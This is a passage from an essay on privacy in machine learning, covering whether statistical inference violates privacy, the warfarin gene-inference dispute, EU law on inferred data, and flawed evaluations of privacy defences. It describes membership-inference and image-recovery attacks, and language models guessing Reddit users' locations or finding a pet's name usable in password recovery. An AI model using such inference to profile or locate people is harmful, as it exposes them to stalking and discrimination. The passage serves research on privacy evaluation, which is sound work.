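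These methods would suit some of the hospital's decisions. If it gives its staff an assistant that writes letters, it can test whether a sick note to Ana's employer includes her diagnosis, because there is a settled norm that the employer needs the dates of her absence and not the reason. It can run the test a thousand times and count the failures. But such tests can't determine whether the hospital should have trained its model on her records. Someone first has to decide whether that flow serves medicine well enough to justify departing from what patients expect, and doctors, patients and managers may well disagree.

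## Whether inferring a fact about someone violates their privacy

A doctor at a clinic can learn of Ana's disease from a model trained without her records. Under contextual integrity, whether this is a breach depends on who learns it and on what terms. Statisticians and computer scientists have looked for an answer that doesn't depend on who learns it, but the first one they proposed proved impossible to put into practice.

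### Dalenius's goal

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. By that standard, the doctor's inference is a breach, and so are many of the inferences that make medical statistics worth publishing.

Cynthia Dwork's 2006 paper *Differential Privacy* showed that no useful database can guarantee that people with access to it will learn nothing about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. Her example treats a person's exact height as a sensitive fact. Suppose a database gives the average height of women of each nationality, and someone has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The remark alone tells him little, but he can work out her height once he looks up the average, even if she is not in the database.

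The general proof builds a similar hint for any secret. In simplified form:

1. A useful release tells its readers something they could not have predicted. Say it contains the four digits 8350.
2. Someone who knows the underlying data picks a secret, such as the code for Ana's diagnosis, 4172.
3. He adds the two numbers and keeps the last four digits of the result. The sum is 12,522, so the hint is 2522.
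4. The hint alone fits every possible code equally well, because the released digits could have been anything. A reader of the release subtracts 8350, again keeping four digits, and gets 4172.

Adding noise to the release does not prevent this. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, construct hints that work even for a reader who learns the answers only approximately. They assume that the release contains enough unpredictable information to hide the secret and would not reveal the secret without a hint.

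They also concede that their adversary is "arguably contrived", since hardly anyone receives a hint designed to be combined with a particular table. The theorem therefore shows that no useful release is safe against everything a reader might already know, not that ordinary releases usually expose people. But some hints occur naturally. The blog post *cynthia dwork and a brilliant idea* (2015) describes a hypothetical official who lets slip that he gave a charity twice the average donation. Charities often publish their total and their number of donors. If 200 people gave a total of $20,000, the average was $100, so he gave $200.

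Other inferences require no information about the individual beyond what everyone can see. Once a study has shown that smoking causes cancer, anyone who knows that Mr S smokes can infer that he is more likely to get it. Ten experts on differential privacy and cryptography use this example in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021). They argue that counting the inference as a privacy violation would "define science to be a privacy attack".

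### An argument that inference is not a breach

Their position rests on an argument that can be set out in steps:

1. Useful statistics change what observers believe about particular people.
2. They do so whether or not a given person's record was in the data.
3. Data that are not a person's own cannot wrong her in her privacy.
4. So these changes of belief are not breaches of privacy.

The argument applies to people whose records *were* in the data only if we also assume that a change of belief that would have happened anyway does not wrong them either. Differential privacy relies on the same assumption.

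Someone could accept the first premise and still want to limit how much beliefs may change, allowing a slightly higher estimate of Mr S's risk but not a near-certain diagnosis. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) objects to any comparison of beliefs before and after a release, because such a comparison treats general knowledge as a violation. A limit would also rule out the most valuable discoveries. If researchers find that a gene nearly always causes a disease, the finding greatly changes what a doctor believes about every known carrier.

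The second premise is false for some people. If Ana's records are the only ones that describe her disease, a model trained without them cannot recognise it, and the doctor's inference depends on her data after all. Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, propose a way to tell the two situations apart. They remove some people from a dataset, use the rest to predict facts about those who were removed, and treat the accuracy of these predictions as a baseline that harms nobody's privacy. An attack counts only so far as it beats the baseline:

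improvement = (attack's precision − baseline precision) / (1 − baseline precision)

Precision is the share of guesses that are right. High precision can make an attack look more effective than it is if the baseline is also high. An attack that raises precision from a baseline of 94 per cent to 97 per cent has an improvement of 0.5, the same as one that raises it from 50 to 75 per cent, because both halve the share of wrong guesses.

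The US Census Bureau's attack on its own 2010 statistics shows why the baseline matters. Even with perfect information about who lived where, only 75 per cent of the Bureau's guesses about people's race and ethnicity were right. Francis matched that figure by assigning everyone the majority race and ethnicity of their census block. A later attack by the Bureau did beat such guesses for an unusual group, with 95 per cent precision. That group made up about 0.3 per cent of the population when the attacker had only publicly available data on names and addresses.

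### Twins, and data that a person supplies herself

Identical twins are a counterexample to the third premise. If one twin publishes her genome, she also publishes nearly all of her sister's, though the data came from only one of them. Francis and Wagner avoid this problem by restricting their principle to people who are independent of everyone in the dataset. The restriction is sensible for measuring attacks, but it gives up the general claim that other people's data cannot violate one's privacy. The restricted principle doesn't cover Ana's sister or the children of the woman with the breast cancer gene.

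Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, object more broadly. They argue that accurately predicting one record from others can disclose private information, and that differential privacy assumes this does not count. An access theorist has reason to agree, since she cares about what others come to know. Francis and Wagner accept that people can be harmed in this way. For example, a dataset showing that smokers cost more to treat may raise the premiums of a smoker who is not in it, but they deny that this violates his privacy.

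The argument also does not account for the personal data that go into a prediction. An insurer has to know that Mr S smokes before it can apply a general finding to him, and a doctor enters Ana's clinical findings to learn about her disease. The statistics may come entirely from other people, but these inputs are about Mr S and Ana, and someone can obtain or use them wrongly. The argument therefore shows that publishing a general finding does not violate a person's privacy, but applying it to that person still can.

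Bun and colleagues reply that a prediction of someone's ethnicity from her surname and address isn't about her, because it changes if she moves across the country. But any inference changes when the evidence does. A detective who infers from the red clay on a man's boots that he has been to the quarry has found out where the man went, even though the detective would have concluded something else from clean boots.

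### Groups

The second premise considers people one at a time, which can hide an effect on all of them. Suppose the hospital's data show that Ana's disease is common in the north of the city. Any one patient could withdraw without changing that finding, but if all the patients from the north withdrew, it would disappear. Together they supply evidence that an employer could use against anyone who lives there, including people who have never been to the hospital.

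The Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona, objected to research that used members' blood to draw conclusions about the tribe. In the early 1990s, members gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University for what they understood to be a study of diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins. Removing the donors' names would not have resolved the complaint, because the findings concerned the tribe as a whole. In 2010 the university agreed to pay 41 members $700,000 and to return the samples.

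The philosopher Luciano Floridi argued in 2014 that a group can hold a right to privacy. This makes sense for a tribe with a council that can give or refuse permission. It is much harder to apply to smokers, or to a category that exists only in a company's software, such as people who shop late at night and pay in instalments. Nobody can speak for either group, and most people in the software category don't know they belong to it. A right to block findings could also hurt the group, since smokers have the most to gain from learning what smoking does. For groups like these, limits on what employers and insurers may do with a finding seem more useful than a right to suppress it.

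### The warfarin dispute

Computer scientists argued over these questions in the case of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can be ten times higher for one patient than for another, partly for genetic reasons. Too little can lead to a stroke and too much to uncontrolled bleeding. Researchers had therefore trained models to predict a patient's dose from age, height, weight, other medicines and variants of two genes.

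Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, used such a model to infer patients' genes from their doses. Their attacker knows a patient's dose and background but not her genes. He enters each possible variant into the model and chooses the one whose predicted dose best fits the real one, allowing for how common each variant is. For one gene he was right about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for always guessing the most common variant. For the other gene he did no better than guessing. Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that the models leaked information about patients and posed a risk to their privacy.

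Frank McSherry answered in a 2016 post ironically titled "Statistical inference considered harmful". *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes the link between the gene and the dose as a scientific fact that holds for all patients, including those who were never in the study. If using that link is a breach, then the model breaches the privacy of people its makers have never heard of, and the makers can prevent this only by making a model that doesn't work.

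Fredrikson and colleagues also ran the attack on 853 patients whose data had not gone into the model, and it was only three percentage points less accurate. So about 19 of the 22 points by which the attack beat guessing came from medical knowledge that applies to everyone, and about three came from the patient's data having been used in training. McSherry is right about most of the effect. The three-point difference was real, since it persisted on average when the researchers split the patients a hundred different ways. Francis and Wagner call it negligible, which is fair for the typical patient, but an average of three points could hide a few patients who were much more exposed.

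The study also found that preventing the inference itself could harm patients. With differential privacy at an epsilon of 1, the attack on the first gene was only about five points more accurate than guessing, and being in the training data no longer made a difference. But the attack also became less accurate for people outside the training data, presumably because the noise hid much of the link between gene and dose. In simulated trials, models with an epsilon of 5 or less increased the risk of death and other serious outcomes by up to 26 per cent, compared with the usual practice of starting every patient on the same dose.

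### Guesses from ordinary posts

Language models can make similar inferences from what people write. In work presented in 2024, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to guess facts such as their location, income and age. Its first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that suggests the commuter is in Melbourne.

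Systems released since GPT-4 in 2023 work with more than text. For example, Mireshghallah and Li describe models in 2025 that infer precise locations from photographs that seem anonymous. They also had ChatGPT's research tool look for the name of someone's cat, a common answer to password-recovery questions, and it found the name in a comment hidden in a web page's code. The tool found a recorded fact, whereas no one had written down that the commuter lived in Melbourne. In both cases, the person exposed may never have used the model.

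McSherry's reply is hard to apply here. The model would make the same guess if its developers had removed all of the commuter's posts from its training data, so its general knowledge of Melbourne's traffic rules violates nobody's privacy. But the posts that someone gives it to analyse are the commuter's own, so the defence has to be that she published them. That defence is convincing when a reader recognises the hook turn and thinks no more of it, but much less so when a stalker has a model read ten years of her comments to find out where she lives.

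The five notions lead to different verdicts on the two cases:

| Notion | Predicting a warfarin patient's gene | Guessing a writer's location or income |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | No breach, since nobody opened her genetic records | No breach, since anyone could read the posts |
| Anonymity | No breach, since the attacker already knew who she was | A breach if the guesses reveal who is behind a pseudonym |
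| Limited influence | No breach, apart from the small extra accuracy for people in the study | No breach, if the model would guess the same without her data |
| Resistance to attack | A breach compared with guessing the commonest variant, and almost none compared with patients outside the study | No breach, since the attacker learns nothing about the training data |
| Appropriate flow | Depends on whether, say, her doctor or an insurer makes the prediction | Depends on who is guessing, and what for |

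The philosophical definitions also differ. If privacy means limits on what others can know about a person, a correct inference reduces it in both cases. On Menges's source control account, inferring the gene also reduces privacy, because the patient did not choose to reveal it. The writer's case is harder to decide under this view, because she chose to publish the clues.

Wrong guesses are difficult for access theories of privacy to explain. The attacker misidentified the first gene about 42 per cent of the time. An insurer who believes a false prediction about a patient has learned nothing about her, but she may still pay a higher premium. Solove's taxonomy covers this under distortion.

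### Inferred data in European law

European law distinguishes between a general finding and its application to a person. The finding that smoking causes cancer is not personal data, but a note in a smoker's file that he is likely to get cancer is personal data, even if a computer deduced it and he never told anyone.

The EU's Court of Justice has held that the GDPR's stricter rules for sensitive data also cover data from which sensitive facts can be inferred. In 2022 it considered a Lithuanian law under which officials' declarations of interests were published online with the names of their partners. It held that the stricter rules applied because a partner's name, though not sensitive in itself, can reveal someone's sexual orientation. In 2023, in a case about Meta, it added that these rules apply whether or not the information revealed is correct. In 2024 it held that an online order for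 pharmacy-only medicines is health data, even if the customer needs no prescription and may be buying for someone else.

KC and colleagues point out that the law can recognise a harm even when nobody has repeated a record. A company that used a language model to infer people's illnesses from their posts would need to meet one of the conditions for processing health data. It could try to rely on the exception for data that people have manifestly made public, but someone who mentions being tired and thirsty has not made a diagnosis of diabetes public.

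European regulators have been less clear about when inference prevents a dataset from being anonymous. In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party's tests for anonymity included whether someone can deduce an attribute "with significant probability" from other attributes. Taken literally, this test would fail a table showing that nearly all professors have doctorates. Francis and Wagner find support for allowing a baseline level of inference in the same opinion, where the Working Party accepts that some inferences remain "only probabilistic", but they acknowledge that the opinion gives no method for deciding what that level should be.

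Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited, with narrow exceptions, the use of systems that categorize individuals by their faces or other biometric data to deduce their race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. Groups get less protection because the GDPR gives rights to identifiable people. A finding about the north of a city falls outside the GDPR until someone applies it to a resident.

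### Whether AI can infer everything from everything

If a partner's name or a shopping list can be sensitive, perhaps all data are. Some legal scholars have concluded that the law should stop relying on categories such as "health data", because AI can infer facts in those categories from data outside them. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (*Countering Privacy Nihilism*, 2025) call this conclusion privacy nihilism and reject its premise that AI can infer "everything from everything".

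Engelmann and Nissenbaum argue that many famous demonstrations measured something simpler than the researchers claimed. In one, researchers paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire and share their Instagram pictures. They then trained a model to predict the questionnaire results from features such as the pictures' colours, and reported finding markers of depression. But a clinician combines such a questionnaire with other evidence from interviews, examinations and medical history. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call this mistake conceptual overfitting, which means forcing a complex idea to fit whatever data are easy to get. In another study, a model inferred movements from a phone's motion sensor and then emotions from the movements, so an error in the first step could carry over into the second.

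They contrast these projects with AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. It was trained on structures that more than 50,000 biologists had contributed over decades, working from a well-developed theory of what a protein structure is.

This is a good reason to distrust claims that a face reveals someone's politics. It gives less reason to doubt the inferences in the Reddit experiment, because location and age are simple facts that anyone can check, and mentioning a hook turn is evidence that someone lives in Melbourne. An inference can also do damage without being valid. Insurers in many American states set premiums partly by credit scores, and they can do so knowing only that the scores correlate with claims, without knowing why people in debt make more of them.

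Engelmann and Nissenbaum agree that inference defeats any rule based only on the type of data. They would keep the categories of data but also regulate who receives information, in what role and under what conditions. For example, a rule could forbid insurers to use inferred illnesses, whatever data the inference came from.

Such a rule might be hard to enforce. KC and colleagues describe an invented case in which a cancer survivor, who is entitled under national law not to declare the illness, tells a chatbot she is afraid it will return. Later she asks the chatbot to help with an insurance form. It has stored the earlier conversation, and its draft mentions regular hospital check-ups and a "health-related" career break, but not cancer. The insurer's software rates her as a higher risk. Nobody at the company has learned that she had cancer, and the software may never have represented the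 illness itself, so an inspector looking for a forbidden inference might not find one.

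## What goes wrong when methods are compared across notions

Developers promote all six methods in this table as ways to protect privacy. The ratings show what each method would do for Ana under each of the five notions if her hospital applied the method correctly.

| Method | Confidentiality | Anonymity | Limited influence | Resistance to attack | Appropriate flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning with two other hospitals | Partly: her records stay put, but gradients can reveal them | No | No | No: outsiders can still attack the finished model | Partly: fewer people receive her records |
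| DP-SGD with a small epsilon and the patient as the unit | No: the engineers need her records | Partly: the model can't single her out, but the stored records can | Yes | Yes, up to the proven limit | No |
| A 5-anonymous table, published once | No: anyone can read it | Yes, against people who know only the expected details | No | No: her whole group may share a diagnosis | No |
| Encrypted queries to the model | Partly: the hospital can't read what a clinic sends about her | No | No | No: the clinic still reads the answers | Partly: the hospital learns nothing from her later visits |
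| Exact unlearning of her three records | No: her medical file remains | No | Yes, for her alone | Partly: comparing old and new answers can expose her | Partly: it meets her objection, but late |
| An assistant trained on disclosure norms | Partly: its letters reveal less to outsiders | No | No | No: it offers no guarantee against someone who probes for secrets | Mostly, for the norms it has learned |

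No method gets a "yes" in every column, and the most private method changes with the column. The published table does best on anonymity but fails on confidentiality. Exact unlearning limits Ana's influence even better than DP-SGD because it removes the influence of her records entirely, but it does not protect the other 3,999 patients and could harm some of them. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) cites an earlier finding that removing the most exposed records can make others more exposed, known as the "privacy onion" effect. In the paper's test of its own filtering-based defence, however, the remaining images leaked much less than a deliberately vulnerable test image had before filtering, so the effect depends on the method.

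A "no" in the table may only mean that the method was designed for something else. Encrypting queries is not meant to limit a patient's influence on the model, and the hospital could combine several of these methods. Ranking two of them on a single scale, however, can mislead. For example, a model that ignored its training data would get a perfect score for limited influence but could not diagnose anyone.

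### A defence that names one person

Comparisons can go wrong even when everyone measures resistance to attack. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr (2024) illustrate this with an absurd defence called "name and shame". It picks one person, say Ana, and publishes only whether her record was in the training data, so everyone except Ana is perfectly safe.

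Researchers usually test a defence by attacking all the records in a dataset *D*, half of them members of the training data, and pooling the results. For name and shame, any attack on the pooled records satisfies

TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|*D*|

where TPR and FPR are the attack's true and false positive rates, and |*D*| is the number of records. If the hospital tested 8,000 records, the attack could beat guessing by only about 0.01 percentage points, averaged over random choices of who is in the training data. The defence would look excellent, and adding more records to the test would make it look better still. Ana's exposure would stay the same.

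The same problem occurs in a milder form with real models. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 image classifiers, each trained without any defence on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. When they ran the likelihood-ratio attack on all the images together and allowed a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it found 4 per cent of the members. When they gave each image its own threshold and tested the attack across thousands of models, it recognised the most exposed image 99.9 per cent of the time.

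The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as a boat on land or people labelled "truck". A model can't infer such a label from other images, so it has to memorise it. Ana's records may be similarly exposed because her disease is rare.

### Five defences and an empty guarantee

Few researchers can train 20,000 models for every defence they want to test. Aerni and colleagues therefore trained 64 per defence. They added each of 500 test images, known as canaries, to the training data of half the models. They chose canaries to resemble the records that each defence would protect worst. For most defences, they used images with random wrong labels. For self-supervised learning, which relies mainly on unlabelled images, they used unfamiliar images from another dataset.

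They also adapted the attacks. One defence, HAMP, scrambles the confidence values that the likelihood-ratio attack relies on, so they instead gave the model 18 shifted or mirrored copies of an image and counted how many it labelled correctly.

The table gives the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, first with the standard attack on ordinary images and then with the adapted attack on canaries.

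| Defence | Intended protection | Ordinary images | Canaries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Discourages overconfidence and scrambles the reported confidence | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| RelaxLoss | Keeps the training loss above a set level | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SELENA | Learns about each image from models that never trained on it | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| Self-supervised learning (MoCo) | Learns mostly without labels | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
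| Data-free distillation | Trains a second model on synthetic images only | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | Clips gradients and adds noise | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | The same, with weaker protection | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| None | | 13.4% | 100% | 94.1% |

The five heuristic defences rank differently in the two tests. Data-free distillation leaked least on ordinary images but second most on canaries, after RelaxLoss. HAMP leaked least on canaries, but still about ten times as much as DP-SGD at similar accuracy.

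SELENA trains many models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model on their predictions. For each image, it uses only predictions from models that did not train on that image. This would hide a record that resembled no other, but the training data may contain a near-duplicate. Models that trained on a mislabelled image predict the same wrong label for its near-duplicate, and the final model learns from those predictions. The attack found 52.7 per cent of mislabelled images when their duplicate was in the training data half the time, and 99.7 per cent when it was always there. This matters particularly to Ana because she has three records, presumably similar ones, and a defence that protects each of them separately could fail in the same way.

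DP-SGD did best even though its formal guarantee gave practically no protection. Its epsilon was over 3,000 at medium accuracy and over 100 million at high accuracy, and either value allows an observer to go from even odds to practical certainty. But the formal limit covers an adversary who watches every training step on worst-case data, while the adversary in this test saw only the finished model, trained on ordinary photographs. Clipping also cuts large gradients most, and mislabelled images tend to produce large gradients. That probably explains part of the result, but Aerni and colleagues say there is still no theory of how DP-SGD behaves on natural data.

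DP-SGD did not protect privacy best at every level of accuracy. When Aerni and colleagues raised its accuracy to 91.8 per cent, it leaked 63.2 per cent of the canaries, while SELENA leaked fewer and was more accurate. They also used only one dataset, and they can't be sure that they found the worst canaries for any defence. The experiment gives good reason to include a well-tuned DP-SGD model in every comparison, but it doesn't prove that DP-SGD is always the best choice.

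### Patients instead of photographs

Knolle, Menten and colleagues found the same gap between averages and individuals in medicine in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (*Nature*, 2026). For each of seven clinical datasets, including X-rays, heart recordings and health records, they trained 200 diagnostic models on random groups of patients and then attacked the models. They scored each record by how well the attack could distinguish models trained on it from the others, and gave each patient the score of their most exposed record. The attack did little better than guessing over whole datasets, but was nearly perfect for a few patients.

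The risk grew with the size of the model. In one set of skin images, no patients were vulnerable to a near-perfect attack on the smallest model compared, but about one in ten were with the largest. The largest model was also much better at diagnosis, so a hospital that chose a model by its accuracy would have chosen the one that leaked the most.

Some groups were overrepresented among the most exposed 1 per cent of records. In data from an emergency department, the share of patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, was more than twice as high among these records as in the whole dataset. For some patients in the dataset, the attacker needed to know only basic facts such as age, sex, complaint and vital signs.

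Some of these figures may be too high. In *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually train all their comparison models on random parts of one dataset. Such models resemble one another more than models trained on fresh data would, so the attack looks more reliable than it is. Under a common assumption, the AUC for one record, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, is

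AUC = Φ((μ<sub>in</sub> − μ<sub>out</sub>) / √(σ<sub>in</sub>² + σ<sub>out</sub>²))

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores from models trained with and without the record, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If each model trains on half the dataset, the measured variances can be about half what they should be. A record with a true AUC of 0.76 would then appear to have an AUC of 0.84.

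Jälkö and colleagues also found that pooling makes even the average inaccurate. A single threshold for all records produces many false alarms for some and almost none for others. This can change which defence looks more private. They propose corrections for both problems and agree with Aerni and colleagues that tests should concentrate on the most exposed records.

Another follow-up, *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), describes a harm that requires no adversary. It reports that training on a patient's old records shifts the model's predictions for her future records, sometimes after her health has changed. Ana could come to a clinic with a new illness and receive a diagnosis that fits her past health. A hospital that trusted every clinic might see no reason to defend against attacks, but it would still have a reason to limit each patient's influence on the model.

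### Pictures that no longer look like the originals

Two well-known disputes began when researchers used evidence for one notion of privacy to support a claim about another. In 2020, Yangsibo Huang, Zhao Song, Kai Li and Sanjeev Arora proposed InstaHide, a method for sending images to an outside company for training without revealing them. It blends each private image with several others, then flips the signs of the pixel values at random. People can't recognise the results, but a model can learn from them with little loss of accuracy.

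The designers described this as encryption, which suggests a precise guarantee of confidentiality, but they argued only that separating the blended images would take too much computation. They published a challenge inviting others to try. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues ignored the pixels' signs, which made the random flips useless, and trained a network to recognise which blends shared a private image. By combining those blends, they recovered recognisable versions of the private images from 5,000 published ones in less than an hour on a single machine.

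Carlini and colleagues also proved that encodings of this kind can't both satisfy a strict definition of privacy and remain useful for training. A defender could fairly say that InstaHide was never presented as meeting that definition. The recovered pictures are harder to defend, because the word "encryption" implies that the pictures would stay hidden. Even a perfect encoding would have protected only the images sent for training, not what the trained model reveals about them.

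The second dispute concerned dataset condensation, which compresses thousands of images into a small synthetic set that trains a model almost as well. In 2022, Tian Dong, Bo Zhao and Lingjuan Lyu argued in a prize-winning paper that condensation provides "privacy for free". They cited a theoretical analysis and membership inference attacks that had little success. Carlini, Vitaly Feldman and Milad Nasr replied that the analysis was flawed and the experiments showed no statistically significant improvement over a naive baseline. They added that DP-SGD had already achieved better accuracy with a provably lower rate of successful attacks.

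In *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) later used Aerni and colleagues' approach to test four condensation methods, among other techniques. They report that the result depends heavily on how the condensation starts. Some methods begin with real private images and adjust them step by step. With one such method, the attack identified 89 per cent of the canaries that had served as starting images but only 0.2 per cent of the others.

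Another method, which imitates the early stages of ordinary training, seemed much safer when judged by the attack on the finished model, which found only 1.5 per cent of the canaries. But the condensed images looked almost exactly like the private ones. Releasing only the model might be acceptable, but if the hospital published the condensed set, everyone could see its patients' scans, however few canaries the attack found.

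The opposite also happened. Data-free distillation produced a synthetic image that looked nothing like a particular private image, but the first model produced nearly the same outputs for both. The second model was trained on those outputs, so it picked up some of what the first had memorised. Inspecting the images would not have revealed this leak, just as attacking the model did not reveal the other one.

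The meaning of "forgetting" can shift in a similar way. In *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project*, Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues (2024) propose to count a record as forgotten if nobody can do better than guess whether a model was trained on it. They use the likelihood-ratio attack to find vulnerable records, blur those records' effect during training, and use the same attack to check the result. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the risk at least tenfold with no significant loss of accuracy. They offer this as a way to honour the right to be forgotten. But the hospital could "forget" Ana in this sense while it kept using her records against her will, and a stronger attack might reveal that the model was trained on them.

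### Five recurring errors

Most of these misleading comparisons involve one or more of five errors.

1. **Comparing an average with a worst case.** This error persists. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) ranks two standard techniques against overfitting as the best compromise between privacy, accuracy and cost, but leaves tests at low false positive rates to future work.
2. **Comparing a proof with a failed attack.** A model with an epsilon of 8 can look worse than an undefended model on which a weak attack found 2 per cent of the members, even if it leaks far less.
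3. **Confusing protected inputs with protected outputs.** Federated learning keeps records where they are, but Knolle and colleagues note that it gives no protection against their attacks, which need only the finished model's answers.
4. **Ignoring differences in the privacy unit.** Knolle and colleagues also trained models with an epsilon of 1 per record. The attack on some patients was more successful than that limit would allow for a single record, because those patients had contributed several.
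5. **Ignoring differences in utility.** Aerni and colleagues found that none of the original evaluations of the five defences included a DP-SGD model with more than 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, although better ones were possible. The defences then seemed to offer much more accuracy for a little less privacy.

Careful researchers can make these errors too. Zhao and Zhang conclude that no method they tested achieved a better compromise than DP-SGD. But their safest condensed dataset leaked fewer of the canaries than DP-SGD (0.18 per cent against 0.40 per cent) and was less accurate (80.4 per cent against 83.3 per cent), so these figures don't establish which would leak less at equal accuracy. Their stronger argument is that the condensed dataset took about a hundred times as long to produce and use.

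### One measure, an expert list or a declared notion

The simplest remedy would be for everyone to use the same measure. Cyffers argues that any sound method of estimating privacy risk should be expressible in terms of differential privacy, and that anyone who proposes one that isn't should explain why. This would prevent much confusion when comparing training methods, because an epsilon stated with its unit and assumptions has a definite meaning.

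A compulsory epsilon would not help with the other columns of the hospital's table, however. Cyffers accepts that no metric can capture all five parameters of contextual integrity. She also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. She notes that unemployment figures in France often fell because officials had changed who counted as unemployed. A compulsory epsilon would encourage similar tricks, and even without them, models with equal epsilons can leak very different amounts of information.

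Membership inference is the other candidate for a standard measure, and many papers already treat it as one. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that detecting membership does not by itself indicate a privacy risk, especially if the hospital has removed identifying details from the records. The attacker in its test already had a long stretch of the patient's medical history, so there was less left to learn. The objection is much weaker when everyone in the data has the same disease, because membership then reveals the diagnosis.

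In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025), thirteen specialists rated eleven recommendations for measuring privacy in synthetic tables over three anonymous rounds, and agreed on ten. They advised against using distance-based measures on their own. They also judged epsilon an inadequate measure of disclosure unless it is close to 0, and wanted researchers to test differentially private tables in the same way as any others, though Cyffers would presumably disagree.

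The panel recommended measuring two things, whether an adversary can tell who was in the data and whether he can infer facts about them. For the first, many researchers use the F1 score, which combines the share of an attack's guesses that are right with the share of members it finds. Because the score depends on how common members are, the panel compares it with the score of someone who guesses without looking at the synthetic data:

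F<sub>rel</sub> = (F − F<sub>naive</sub>) / (1 − F<sub>naive</sub>)

Suppose the hospital's 4,000 patients come from a town of 40,000. Someone who calls every resident a patient has an F1 score of 0.18. An attack with an F1 score of 0.5 has a relative score of 0.39. The coordinators had suggested 0.2 as a starting point for what counts as too high a relative score, because several earlier papers used it, but the panel could not agree on a threshold.

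This measure has the same weakness as the pooled tests that Aerni and colleagues criticised. If the synthetic table revealed with certainty that Ana was a patient but protected everyone else, the attack's F1 score would be about 0.0005 and its relative score would be below zero, which is low enough for the hospital to publish the table by this measure.

The panel also recommended testing all records instead of a preselected "vulnerable" group, because the worst cases may lie outside it. Aerni and colleagues had found the same problem, although the recommendation seems to contradict them. When they pooled the 500 most exposed images in CIFAR-10, the attack found 63 per cent of the members, well below the 99.9 per cent for the worst image. Both groups would ideally test each record individually. Because that takes too much computation, Aerni and colleagues used canaries, which are artificial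 records planted for the test, not a selection of real ones.

Another recommendation is that a test should use the population the adversary would search. Pilgram and colleagues simulated a dataset of 1,000 young people with HIV in Ottawa. Most tests would compare them only with other young people in the city who have HIV. There were 2,172 in total, so a random guess that one of them is in the data would be right 46 per cent of the time. But an adversary who wants to find out whether an acquaintance has HIV has to search among all 322,835 young people in the city, where a random guess would be right 0.3 per cent of the time. The simulated attack was also much less precise in this larger group. A test limited to people with HIV therefore gives the wrong answer about the risk from this adversary.

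The framework is useful, but its consensus comes from a narrow group. The organisers recruited mainly from one journal's editorial board and one conference's committee, and left out patients and ethicists because they wanted a technical assessment. The panel agreed that only people in the dataset can suffer a meaningful disclosure of their attributes, and left harm to others to "a broader ethical framework". This choice of notion would exclude Ana's complaint if the hospital deleted her records and a doctor still inferred her disease.

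The third remedy is for each paper to state its notion of privacy and its threat model, and to compare its method only with methods tested under the same ones. A company could still choose whichever notion makes its product look best, but readers could at least see the choice and object to it. Papers could also use standard measures within each notion, such as epsilon for limited influence and the panel's tests for synthetic tables. This is the best of the three remedies for comparisons across notions, because the other two work only once people have agreed on what they want to protect.

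### A short reporting list

The list below shortens Mulligan and colleagues' fourteen dimensions to fit in a paper. It leaves out their question about why privacy matters, which an engineering paper can rarely settle, and adds evidence and utility. The entries use invented figures to describe a diagnostic model that Ana's hospital has trained with DP-SGD.

| Item | Question | The hospital's entry |
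|---|---|---|
| Notion | What has to hold for privacy to be intact? | The model behaves almost the same without any one patient's data |
| Subject and unit | Whose privacy is it, and what counts as one item? | The 4,000 patients in the training data; all of a patient's records together |
| Target | What does the method protect? | What the finished model reveals, but not the stored records |
| Adversary | Who is it, and what can it see and know? | Anyone with the model, even if they know every other patient's records |
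| Evidence: proof | What is the proven limit? | Epsilon 2 and delta 1 in 10,000 for adding or removing a patient, calculated for the sampling actually used |
| Evidence: test | Which attack failed or succeeded, and on whom? | The likelihood-ratio attack on 50 patients with rare diseases found 3% of members at a false positive rate of 1%; the proof allows 7.4% |
| Utility | What does the protection cost, and whom? | 84% of diagnoses correct instead of 88%; for rare diseases, 15% instead of 50% |
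| Duration | How long does the protection last? | For any number of queries; training another model on the same records weakens it |
| Gaps | Which complaints remain? | Use without consent, theft of the records, inferences from other people's data |

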